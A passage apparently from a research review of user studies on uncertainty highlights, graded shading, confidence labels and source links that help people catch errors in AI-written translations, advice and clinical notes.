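With highlights, people rejected 62% of bad advice instead of 44%, a significant reduction in over-reliance. But they also accepted less good advice, 52% instead of 66%. Although this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), it was nearly as large as the improvement on bad advice. For 100 pieces of good advice and 100 of bad, these rates give 114 correct decisions with highlights and 110 without. If 97% of the advice were good and people behaved the same way, highlights would reduce the share of correct decisions from 65% to 52%.

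The reminder was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04), and people who saw it made 127 correct decisions by the same count. This is modest evidence that reminders work, because the researchers made many comparisons and the benefit did not extend to the jars. They also compared each intervention only with plain advice, so the experiment doesn't establish that a reminder is better than highlights. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed reminder may also lose its effect once people have seen it hundreds of times.

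In the jar task, highlights mainly made people hesitate. The researchers measured how far each person moved from their first estimate towards the model's number. When they counted any move of more than half the distance as accepting the advice, highlights made almost no difference to acceptance. When they counted only people who adopted the model's number almost exactly, acceptance of good advice fell from 47% without highlights to 30% with them.

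Several factors may explain why the highlights did not help people separate good advice from bad. An argument about a logic question can fail because one step does not follow from another, even if every word was a probable choice. The researchers had also deliberately produced advice for wrong answers, so the token probabilities may have had little connection with whether the advice was right. Participants could check a red word only by thinking about the question again, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. Before seeing any advice, they had answered just 36% of the logic questions correctly.

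### Serious errors in translations

Translators are in a better position to check because they have the original text beside the draft. In QE4PE, Sarti and colleagues asked 24 professional translators to correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts totaling nearly 6,800 words. The translations came from NLLB, an open model that Meta released in 2022.

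Six translators worked without highlights, and six worked with each of these kinds:

- *Consensus highlights* marked the passages that at least two of three other professionals had changed, much like the edit model for code.
- *Detector highlights* came from XCOMET, a model trained on translation errors that people had marked.
- *Dropout highlights* marked the words that Monte Carlo dropout scored as most uncertain.

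Before creating the highlights, the researchers planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as changed numbers and reversed meanings. The table shows how many translators corrected some of these errors:

| Planted error | No highlights | Consensus | Dropout | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Verb with the opposite meaning | 67% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
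| Missing "no" or "not" | 50% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Added content | 100% | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| Average of all 13 errors | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

The paper reports an overall improvement of 16 to 20 percentage points. The results for single errors are much less certain because each rests on six people. Still, the missing negation suggests that translators may leave an error uncorrected even when it is highlighted. The English said a medical study had found no significant differences, but the altered translation said it had found them. The dropout highlights marked this error in both languages, but only a third of the translators who saw them corrected it.

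The highlights themselves probably account for at least part of the improvement. The detector marked six of the planted errors in both languages, and translators who saw its highlights corrected 78% of these, compared with 61% for translators without highlights. It missed three others in both languages, and translators corrected 36% of these with highlights and 39% without. This is the pattern to expect if the marks, rather than greater care overall, helped translators find more errors, though nine errors are too few to be sure.

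Marking more of the errors did not lead to more corrections. Dropout highlights covered all 13 errors in both languages and consensus highlights covered 65%, but translators corrected about the same share with either. The consensus figure also supports the worry about edit models, because highlights based on the shared corrections of three professionals per text still missed about a third of the planted errors.

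None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. Sarti and colleagues compared each translator's speed with highlights to their speed on a later set of texts without them. With highlights, two-thirds of the translators were slower on medical texts, some taking twice as long, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts. The researchers suggest that translators often search for the right term when they see a highlight in a medical text, while a highlight in a post may mark clumsy wording that is quick to fix.

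Highlights were also associated with more editing in Italian but less in Dutch. Italian translators changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while Dutch translators changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may play a part. But only three people in each language worked without highlights, so the difference could also reflect those translators' personal habits.

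### Highlighting both sides of a disagreement

A highlight in the translation alone tells the translator where to look, but not which words of the original to compare. Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023), in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, marked both. One of their examples is an English sentence that calls a song a "national anthem" where the French has "chant patriotique", a patriotic song. Their method finds such pairs in four steps:

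1. A model scores how closely the two sentences match in meaning.
2. Software lines up phrases in one sentence with phrases in the other. A phrase with no counterpart can also be a candidate.
3. The software deletes each pair of phrases in turn and has the model score what remains.
4. It highlights the pair whose removal brings the sentences closest in meaning, with a preference for short phrases. It then repeats the process until the remaining text matches or no further deletion helps.

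The scoring model was a version of BERT, a language model from 2018. On English text, the resulting highlights matched human highlights fairly well (an F1 of 0.62). LIME and SHAP, two common methods for explaining a model's predictions, both scored 0.41, slightly below the 0.43 from highlighting words at random. LIME and SHAP score each word separately, so they can miss how a phrase in one language relates to a phrase in the other.

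The researchers tested the highlights in two small studies with bilingual crowd workers. In one, 12 people for each of two language pairs looked for subtle differences in meaning, such as "the title of executive producer" becoming "a senior role". People with highlights found more of the differences and raised fewer false alarms, although the researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.1). Their agreement with one another (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) also rose, from 0.51 to 0.66 for English and French and from 0.33 to 0.52 for English and Spanish.

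The other study used a task closer to checking for serious errors. Forty people examined 50 English translations of Portuguese texts. Thirty translations were correct, 10 contained errors from a standard test set, and 10 had a small change that reversed the meaning, such as "harms" in place of "benefits". Highlights significantly increased the share of reversed meanings that people found. They made no significant difference for the standard errors, many of which were whole invented phrases. Briakou and colleagues think people noticed these phrases without highlights, partly because they made the translation visibly longer than the original, but sometimes rated them as minor.

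As in the car experiment, the choice of material favoured the highlights. The scoring model had already judged all 30 correct translations equivalent to the original, which probably reduced false alarms. Some participants still complained about "a high percentage of false positives". The errors were also artificial and appeared in 40% of the translations.

### Why the results differ

The experiments used different tasks, participants and models, so any explanation of the pattern is partly a matter of judgement. The pattern seems to depend most on how well the highlights matched the errors, whether people could check the highlighted text, and whether the researchers measured serious errors or overall quality.

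| Experiment | Where the highlights fell | How people could check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Mostly on errors, by design | Ask again and get correct figures | Accuracy rose from 26% to 53% and 58% |
| Code, probability highlights (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Often on correct code | Run the tests | No benefit |
| Code, edit highlights (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Mostly on errors | Run the tests | Faster than with probability highlights |
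| Logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | On improbable words | Think again | Less over-reliance, but no clear gain in appropriate reliance |
| Planted translation errors (Sarti and colleagues) | On most planted errors and much correct text | Compare with the original | 60–63% corrected, against 44% |
| Phrase pairs in translations (Briakou and colleagues) | On differences in meaning | Compare the two marked phrases | More reversed meanings found |

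The code experiment gives the best evidence that placement matters, because it moved the highlights without changing the drafts or the amount of colour. QE4PE seems to conflict with this, since highlights from three quite different sources led to similar numbers of corrections, but all three sources marked most of the planted errors. A better source may make little difference once the highlights cover most of the serious errors and the translator can check each highlighted span against the original.

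A highlight also cannot give reviewers knowledge they lack. A doctor can check a highlighted "10 mg" by listening to one moment of the recording, but a reader who sees a highlighted step in an unfamiliar argument may only become more suspicious of the whole argument. That would explain why people in the logic experiment rejected more advice of both kinds.

Measuring average quality can hide a real benefit. Correcting 16 to 19 percentage points more of the 13 planted errors means that each translator caught about two more. The main texts had 325 segments, most of them about a sentence long. If each of those two corrections raised its segment's quality score by 50 points out of 100, the average over all segments would rise by only 0.3 points, so it is unsurprising that Sarti and colleagues found no notable difference in average quality between the displays. In a medical text, however, those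 two errors could matter more than all the minor wording changes combined.

### Measured benefit and users' opinions

Most translators in QE4PE said that the highlights did not influence their edits or help them find errors they would otherwise have missed. They generally did not think the highlights improved their speed or the quality of their work, and some found them distracting. Even among the six people with consensus highlights, only one described them as helpful. However, the translators with highlights corrected more of the serious errors than those without.

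Both findings can be true. Translators see every unnecessary highlight, and there were many. They changed only 20% to 37% of the highlighted characters, depending on the language and the kind of highlight. Those figures somewhat understate how often the highlights were justified, because the interface coloured whole words and an edit may change only a few letters. But translators can't know which errors they would have missed without highlights, and two extra corrections over a long job are easy to overlook.

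People's opinions in the other experiments also did not closely match the benefits they got. People who saw highlights while choosing cars made better choices than the plain-text group but rated the tool slightly lower, though the difference in ratings was not significant. They were also more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources. The programmers rated the edit highlights as neither useful nor useless, and their rankings of the three tools seemed to depend more on how good the draft code was. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the advice with highlights rated it significantly less accurate and helpful than people who saw the same advice without them.

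People can also like highlights that have not clearly helped them. The crowd workers who checked Portuguese translations rated their highlights 3.9 out of 5 for usefulness, although the highlights significantly improved detection of only one of the two kinds of error. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether highlights help. In the logic questions, people with highlights gained more confidence after making the wrong decision about the advice than after making the right one. A company that chose its display by satisfaction survey could reject highlights that help reviewers catch serious errors, or keep ones that do little.

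### Newer models

None of these experiments used a model newer than GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. People probably respond to coloured words much as they did then, but the errors they have to find have changed. One of the Codex drafts was full of syntax that does not exist in Python, a mistake that current coding assistants seldom make. The remaining errors may be harder to recognise, even when highlighted. Repeating the experiments with the newest commercial models may also require another source of highlights, since several of those models do not provide token probabilities.

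More recent methods may place highlights more accurately. If an interface had flagged claims using the sampling labels of Zhang and colleagues, 78% of its flags on general-knowledge answers would have marked actual errors. The researchers attribute the false alarms to correct claims that the model phrased inconsistently. They did not test whether highlighting these spans helps people correct errors.

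Recent user studies have mostly addressed other questions. Villavicencio and colleagues compared uncertainty scores for words, reasoning steps and whole answers. *U-Lens* (2026) gave people long AI-written answers about historical events, scientific concepts and well-known people, and asked them to highlight whatever seemed uncertain. The participants explained what made them doubt each passage, what they might do about it and what further information would help. Many of the programmers who worked with Codex had also wanted further information, in their case an explanation of why a piece of code was highlighted.

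## Shading every word and showing numerical scores

A *graded display* gives reviewers more information than a highlight does by tinting every part of the text according to its score, or by printing the score as a number. Slightly doubtful spans then look different from very doubtful ones, which could help a reviewer decide what to check first. So far, though, graded displays have been better at earning people's approval and trust than at helping them find errors.

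### Choices in a graded display

The designer has to choose the size of the unit to shade, such as a word or a phrase. In the sentence "Takes amlodipine 10 mg every morning", with the token probabilities used earlier, "10" has an uncertainty of 0.40, "morning" 0.15, "every" 0.10, "takes" 0.05, "amlodipine" 0.04 and "mg" 0.01. A highlight with a cut-off of 0.3 would colour only "10". A graded display would also make "morning" darker than "amlodipine", but that difference may mean only that there were several natural ways to say when the patient takes the tablet. Shading the whole phrase in one colour removes such distracting differences, but the doctor then has to work out which detail is doubtful.

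The 12 people who marked doubtful passages for *U-Lens* varied the unit they marked, choosing single dates, whole sentences, paragraphs and relations between statements. One person noticed that the answer described the same object as first observed in 1054 and "first detected" in 1968. Shading either date darker would not have shown that the two conflicted.

The choice of colours matters because many people cannot easily tell red from green. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) used a scale from red for false to green for true, and acknowledged that it was a poor choice for colour-blind readers. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) used orange for doubtful text and blue for reliable text, both from an accessible palette. Another solution is a single colour that darkens as doubt increases, because readers can judge doubt by lightness alone.

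Green also has the drawback of suggesting that someone has approved the text. Zhang and colleagues advise against any visual convention implying that unflagged text has been verified.

Few readers could tell a shade for 0.31 from one for 0.34, so a continuous scale shows more precision than people can use. The developer also has to decide which scores get which colours, and that choice can make the same text look alarming or safe. Do and colleagues changed their scale between two experiments because the scores in the second were mostly high, and the original scale would have shown few differences between them.

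An interface can hide exact numbers until the reviewer points at a word. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* did this and added a slider that removed the shading below a chosen level. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends showing numbers where people expect statistical information, and otherwise translating them into familiar concepts or suggested actions. For the doctor, "compare this dose with the recording" would be more useful than "0.40".

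### Word shading and agreement with the AI

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three sizes of unit in one experiment with 192 people in the United States. Nearly all had a university degree, and none had a medical job. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that were difficult for a layperson. Everyone read the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, four correct and four incorrect, and could open the links in each answer or search the web before deciding.

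The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays:

- **No scores:** the answer alone.
- **Whole answer:** a bar showing one uncertainty score, which the model had stated itself.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram with a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The model stated these scores too, and the researchers then adjusted them with a calibration method.
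- **Words:** red shading based on token probabilities, with exact values on demand and the slider.

| | No scores | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Gave the right answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Word shading significantly raised agreement with the AI, but none of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The reason is visible when the right and wrong AI answers are separated:

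| | No scores | Word shading |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% |

Agreement rose by nearly six points in both rows, and the effect of shading did not differ significantly between them. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people would make about 131 correct decisions with or without shading. If 97% of the answers were right and people behaved the same way, shading would raise the share of correct decisions from 82% to 87% but lower the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 48% to 43%. A company that measured only overall accuracy would count this as a success, even though its reviewers would catch fewer errors.

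Red shading made people more willing to accept an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that this is because word-level scores reassure people about individual parts of an answer. Language models are often overconfident, so a wrong answer can contain mostly pale words. The researchers deliberately did not select answers whose scores matched their accuracy. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlights based on token probabilities tended to make people accept less advice. The amount of red on the screen might explain the difference, but neither experiment varied it separately.

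Participants disagreed about the word shading. Some said it guided their attention to things worth checking, while others called it "visual noise".

When people saw scores on reasoning steps, by contrast, they opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no scores, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They did not agree with the AI more often, so they had not simply become more trusting. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the scores and arguments instead of outside evidence. People who saw these scores still searched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, a difference that was not significant with word shading or with no scores. But this selective checking did not lead to more right answers.

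The experiment cannot show that the size of the unit caused these effects, because each size had its own estimation method and its own display. For example, the diagram could have caused the drop in link-clicking, and the token probabilities could have caused the rise in agreement. The researchers defend this design as realistic because different units call for different methods in practice. They also compared the scores across displays to remove obvious conflicts.

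The task was also simpler than reviewing a document. People accepted or rejected a single conclusion, whereas a doctor has to find the wrong dose in a note that is mostly right. Shading might help someone find one false detail even if it doesn't change their mind about a whole answer, but this experiment did not measure that.

### Shaded phrases at IBM

Do and colleagues at IBM asked employees what they thought of six designs for marking up an answer. They ran two experiments, each with 104 people, using questions about films, company policy and medicine. Each person saw an answer with errors beside a source text that they were to treat as correct. The answer was unmarked at first, then had its words or phrases marked in one of three styles: shading on everything, highlights on low scores only, or numbers with coloured underlines.

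The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| Display | Trust, experiment 1 | Trust, experiment 2 | Ease of checking, experiment 1 | Ease of checking, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| All phrases shaded | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Low-scoring phrases highlighted | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Numbers on phrases | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
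| All words shaded | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 |
| Low-scoring words highlighted | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 |
| Numbers on words | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

Shading every phrase was the most popular design, and people in the second experiment ranked it significantly above all the others. However, it made checking seem significantly easier than plain text only in the first experiment. People in that experiment also trusted the word-level designs more than the phrase-level ones.

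Showing a number on every word did worst in the second experiment, where one participant found the text hard to read. The company-policy answer had 39 marked words, compared with 10 in the first experiment, so a design that works on a short answer may be a nuisance on a longer one. Do and colleagues also suggest that colours may have done better than exact numbers partly because each colour stands for a range. A range may also be less misleading than an exact number, since the score is only an estimate.

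The scores in these experiments were based on more information than a real detector would have. In the first experiment, the researchers wrote the answer and assigned the scores by hand. In the second, they planted errors in a correct AI answer, and software scored each word or phrase by its similarity to the original answer, which a real detector would lack.

Trust rose even though the wording of the answer stayed the same and, in the first experiment, about half of it was wrong. The rise may have been reasonable, because people who had already noticed the errors had grounds to trust a system that marked them. The few who had first rated the answer as accurate (17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other) lowered their trust after seeing the marks. Do and colleagues take this as a sign that the designs may help people calibrate their trust. However, these people's trust might have fallen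 anyway, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time.

### Removing or blurring doubtful statements

If the software rates a statement as likely false, it could withhold the statement instead of colouring it. Do and Geyer tested this idea with 148 IBM employees, who acted as journalists writing about people they had barely heard of. Each participant read four AI-written biographies in one of five versions. In their example, the doubtful part of a sentence about a man's move is "to Paris in 1950". The software could show that part in orange, replace it with "[..]", or change it to "another country in the 1950s". Another version highlighted the reliable text in blue.

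After each biography, the participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the Wikipedia article to check.

| Version | Statements judged correctly | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| Doubtful text in orange | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| Reliable text in blue | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| Doubtful text removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
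| Doubtful text made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

People trusted the AI significantly more when the software had removed or blurred the doubtful text than in any of the other three versions. They also judged significantly more statements correctly than people who saw the orange highlights. The orange group scored lower than people who saw plain text, but that difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in Wikipedia use.

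Here the extra trust was justified, because the remaining text was more accurate. Human annotators had labelled every claim as true or false, so the software removed or blurred only the false ones. On average, 43% of the claims in the original biographies were false.

At the sensitive setting described earlier, a real detector would delete an average of 9.7 correct claims from the doctor's note along with 2.4 wrong ones. Missing correct claims are harder to notice than false alarms on visible text. A marker such as "[..]" would show where something was missing, but the doctor would have to restore it from the recording.

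Blurring also removes information. "Takes amlodipine every morning" is true whether the dose is 5 mg or 10 mg, but it no longer gives the dose. The participants in this study did not rate the shortened versions as significantly less complete, but they knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies and would have had difficulty noticing missing details. Do and Geyer say that their findings do not apply to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. They suggest letting readers point at the text to reveal what the software has hidden.

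### Why trust and ease are poor measures of error detection

Do and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the AI and how easy its answer was to check, but did not count the errors people found. The ratings and the number of errors found can move in opposite directions. Suppose a detector wrongly gives "10 mg" a high score, so the dose is shaded green. The doctor may find the note easier to check, because the colours seem to show which parts need attention, and may trust the scribe more. Both ratings would rise even though the wrong dose went into the record. With an accurate detector, the same doctor might find all three errors and trust the scribe less.

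In Do and Geyer's study, people who saw orange highlights rated their own understanding of when the AI might be wrong highest, at an average of 3.69 out of 5, but judged the fewest statements correctly. People who read the vague version gave the lowest average rating, 2.97, and judged the most statements correctly. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant, but they give no reason to use ratings instead of counting errors.

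### What people think "confidence" means

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied simpler signs of confidence with a much larger sample. In June 2025, 5,151 American adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer, which explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the possible answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

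Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a high or low confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated it again.

The signs had small effects on the first ratings. People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a sign of low confidence. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so an arbitrary label influenced people roughly as much as the content did. The type of sign mattered little, and the ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no sign.

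Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of sign no longer affected their trust or their overall impression. People who know the truth have little need for a confidence label, so the signs may still help a doctor who has to approve a note without knowing whether it is right. A stronger reason to doubt the signs is that their effects were small to begin with. The experiment also measured opinions about a single screenshot, and people had nothing to correct and no decision to make, so it cannot show whether the signs would help reviewers find errors.

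Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, who all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed about what confidence meant. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Suppose the scribe put "97% confident" at the top of the doctor's note. Depending on the reader, it could mean that:

- 97 of the 100 claims are right.
- The note has a 97% chance of being entirely right.
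- 97% of the note comes from the recording.
- The AI has already checked its work.

These readings lead to different decisions. If each of the 100 claims independently had a 97% chance of being right, the whole note would have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of being right. The third reading could be true even of a note that repeats an error in the recording. The last is the most dangerous for a reviewer, and one interviewee said that a very confident answer would not need checking because the AI had already verified it.

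A score that combines several measures is even harder to interpret. In *HILL*, Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) built a prototype that added highlights and an overall confidence score to ChatGPT's answers. The score combined the model's rating of its own answer with the number of suspected errors, the number of working source links, political slant and signs of paid content. One person who tried an early version wondered what a score of 70% was based on.

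In a test with 128 questions, the average score was 83.8 for correct answers and 82.4 for wrong ones, so the score hardly distinguished between them. Even so, 17 survey respondents rated the prototype's answers as more valid than ChatGPT's and said they were less critical of its factual statements. Leiser and colleagues acknowledge that this could increase over-reliance when the prototype misses an error.

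### When shading is worth showing

A highlight only has to separate the spans worth checking from the rest, whereas a graded display implies that each shade carries a different risk of error. Developers can test this by measuring the error rate for each shade on documents like those the reviewers will see. Suppose 1% of the palest spans are wrong, 1% of the medium ones and 12% of the darkest. The medium shade then adds no information, and a plain highlight on the darkest spans would serve reviewers just as well.

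Reviewers also need a practical way to check a shaded span, and enough reason to do so. Scores may discourage checking, as the fall in link-clicking suggests, so shading should lead reviewers to evidence, not replace it. *U-Lens* does this by ranking the doubtful passages by priority, explaining the concern about each and suggesting responses. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient and less demanding than confidence cues did. The sample was small, and the system changed several things at once, so the benefit may not come from the explanations alone.

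If the scores pass these tests, it makes sense to leave low-risk text uncoloured, use two or three shades for the rest and show numbers only on request. Designers should also confirm that full shading helps reviewers find more errors than a plain highlight does, because its popularity does not show this.

The display needs a legend that explains what the score measures. For a detector that compares the note with the transcript, the legend could read: "Darker orange means less support in the transcript. Uncoloured text may also be wrong. Colours cannot show missing information." For token probabilities, the first sentence would have to be "Darker orange means the AI was less sure which word to write". Uncertainty about which word to write is a much weaker reason to suspect an error than a lack of support in the transcript. A percentage also needs a plain explanation, such as "About 12 in 100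 phrases with this score are wrong", which the developer should include only after checking that it is true for that kind of document.

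## Linking each statement to its source

With highlights or shading, the doctor can see that "10 mg" is doubtful but still has to find the patient's words in a twenty-minute recording. With a source link, the doctor can click on the dose to open the evidence for it. Links also don't depend on an uncertainty score, so an interface can attach them to every statement, including wrong ones that detectors miss. But links help only if the reviewer opens them, and an unopened link can make a wrong statement look checked.

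### Three kinds of link

A *citation* points to a whole document, such as a web page or a court judgment. Some systems find documents first and have the model write from them, while others have the model write first and then look for documents. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) used the second method in an experiment for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, sending each finished answer to Google and attaching the top results. A page found this way may confirm the answer even though the model didn't write the answer from it.

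A *passage link* points to the sentence or phrase that supports a statement. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, built an interface that adds such links to plain-language summaries of medical records. It sends GPT-4 three prompts in a row:

1. Summarise the record briefly, without jargon.
2. Split the summary into claims that are as small as possible.
3. Match each claim to a passage in the record.

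The summary and the record appear side by side, with the linked claims in light blue. When the reader points at a claim, the claim and its passage both turn a deeper blue. Pointing at a passage in the record highlights the matching claim in the summary.

The model chooses the passages after writing the summary, so a link shows where the model later found support, not what it used while writing. Kambhamettu and colleagues had specialists in clinical informatics review 159 links from ten records. The specialists judged 129 completely correct (81%) and 12 wrong, mostly because the summary contained invented information. The other 18 connected phrases with slightly different meanings, such as "sore throat and cough" and "rhinopharyngitis", an illness that does not always cause both. Checking a typical 150-word summary and its links against a 300-word record took the specialists 10 to 25 minutes,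 so a busy clinic could not have an expert approve every link in advance.

A *symbolic reference* is an instruction to copy a value from a database field. Suppose a patient's medication list has a field called "amlodipine dose" that contains "5 mg". The model writes the field's name in place of the dose, and ordinary software replaces the name with the field's contents. The model never writes the number, so it cannot miscopy it, and the software can show the source field when the doctor points at the dose.

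Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues call this method SymGen in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (2023). The model can write the references as it goes, or write ordinary prose first and then replace the values with references, which takes about twice as many tokens. The researchers tested the one-step version on summaries of 20 basketball games, written from long tables of scores. Three of them checked the references and judged that more than 99% pointed to the right field. A simpler program that searched the finished text for values from the table was right only 35% to 46% of the time, because a "12" in the text could match many cells.

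SymGen requires data already sorted into fields, so it suits laboratory results and medication lists better than a conversation, in which the patient's "5 mg" is spoken and not stored in a field.

### How links can be wrong

The source may not exist, as when a model invents a court case. Software can catch many of these errors by checking whether a cited document exists or whether a linked passage appears word for word in the record. SymGen exposes such errors automatically, because it displays a reference to a missing field as "undefined" in the text.

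The source may also be real but irrelevant. A link from "lungs clear" might lead to the moment when the doctor asked about breathlessness. Symbolic references can fail in the same way by copying a real number from the wrong cell.

An error is hardest to notice when the link opens the right passage but the statement draws a wrong inference from it. In the example note, a link from "no longer taking ibuprofen" could open the moment when the patient spoke of cutting down, and the doctor would still have to notice that cutting down is not stopping. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) includes a ChatGPT answer with a similar error. It stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half.

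| Link | What the reviewer opens | What software can rule out | What the reviewer must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A whole document | Documents that don't exist | Where the evidence is, and whether it supports the statement |
| Passage link | A sentence or phrase | Passages that aren't in the source | Whether the passage supports the statement |
| Symbolic reference | A field and its value | Missing fields and miscopied values | Whether it is the right field, and whether the surrounding words are true |

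The last entry in the table matters because SymGen protects only the copied values. In "Stopped amlodipine 5 mg last week", the dose could be linked to the source even if the patient never stopped the drug. Links, like highlights, also cannot show what the output left out.

### What "supported" can mean

Most systems treat a statement as either supported by its source or not. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue that this hides differences readers need to know about. They gave four commercial AI systems a report that listed an invented company's total revenue for a quarter as $847.2 million, then asked for the company's revenue that quarter. One system repeated the figure, one quoted it with some surrounding words, one rounded it to "over $847 million", and one reworded the sentence, changing "total revenue" to "revenue". The report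 supports all four answers, but the last relies on the assumption that the reader means total revenue.

The answer to a question such as "Is Acme doing well?" comes less directly from the text. The model has to apply some standard for doing well, select figures and phrases as evidence, and draw a conclusion from them. A link from "yes" to the revenue figure would be accurate, but the reader could accept the figure and still disagree with the conclusion.

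Clinical notes contain the same range. If the patient says "I take five milligrams every morning", the statement could appear in the note in at least three forms:

- **Quotation:** Patient reports taking "five milligrams every morning".
- **Paraphrase:** Takes amlodipine 5 mg daily.
- **Inference:** Takes medication as prescribed.

The quotation, the paraphrase and the inference could all link to the same sentence. The doctor can check the quotation at a glance. The paraphrase adds the name of the drug, which must come from elsewhere in the conversation. The inference is true only if the prescription is for 5 mg each morning and the patient rarely misses a dose, and the doctor can't confirm either from the linked sentence.

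Sarkar and colleagues propose labelling each statement with the kind of support it has, so that readers know which statements to check more carefully. They have not tested the idea with users, and they acknowledge some practical problems. Almost any inference depends on an unstated assumption, so the list of labels could grow too long to use. Many statements also draw on several passages, some of which may conflict. Even a short list could still help reviewers, because the doctor would know from an "inferred" label that reading the passage is not enough to check the statement.

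### Finding errors with passage links

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested Traceable Text with 21 people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council, and analysed the answers of 20. Each person answered four questions about summaries in which GPT-4 had made real errors, and four about summaries that experts had verified. Half of the questions in each set came with links. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

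| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Correct answers, verified summaries | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Average time, summaries with errors | 2.9 min | 1.8 min |

The improvement on summaries with errors was highly significant, while the difference on verified summaries could be due to chance. Although people did far better with links, they did not feel more confident or find the questions easier. People who trusted a false summary without links did not notice they had missed anything.

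This is the largest improvement in error handling among the studies of source links discussed here, but the task made errors easier to find than in ordinary reviewing. Each question directed the reader to the part of the summary containing the error, whereas the doctor has to suspect "10 mg" before looking for the evidence. The records were also short, and the result might differ for a two-hour meeting or a thick case file. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a reader overestimate a summary's accuracy.

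SymGen's links also saved time, but people were equally likely to find errors with or without them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online to judge summaries of basketball games against tables of statistics. Each person judged two summaries with links and two without, and earned a reward for correct answers. In the wrong summaries, the researchers had replaced one reference with another whose value differed by no more than two. People were 20% faster with links and rated the task 14% easier.

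The type of error may explain the difference between the studies. In Traceable Text, a reader who pointed at a false claim often saw a passage that contradicted it. In the basketball summaries, a reader who pointed at a wrong number found the same number in the table, because the software had copied it from the wrong cell. To spot the error, they had to notice that the cell belonged to another player or statistic. If this explanation is right, an interface should show the field's full name as prominently as its value. For the doctor, "amlodipine, current dose, 5 mg" would be easier to check than "5 mg" alone.

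### Citations that few people open

Ding and colleagues measured how citations affect trust when people ask their own questions. Each of the 303 participants asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one per answer, and some saw five. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got links taken at random from other participants' questions.

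Answers without citations had an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a model that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random reduced it by 0.27. Random citations therefore seem to have raised trust by about 0.13 points overall. This effect is very small, so the paper's claim that even random citations increase trust deserves caution. In the 5,151-person experiment described earlier, source icons also had little effect on people's ratings.

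The stronger result is that participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, even though pointing at a citation showed its web address, which was often enough to reveal that it had nothing to do with the question. When participants did check random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. People who checked a citation also tended to trust the answer less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

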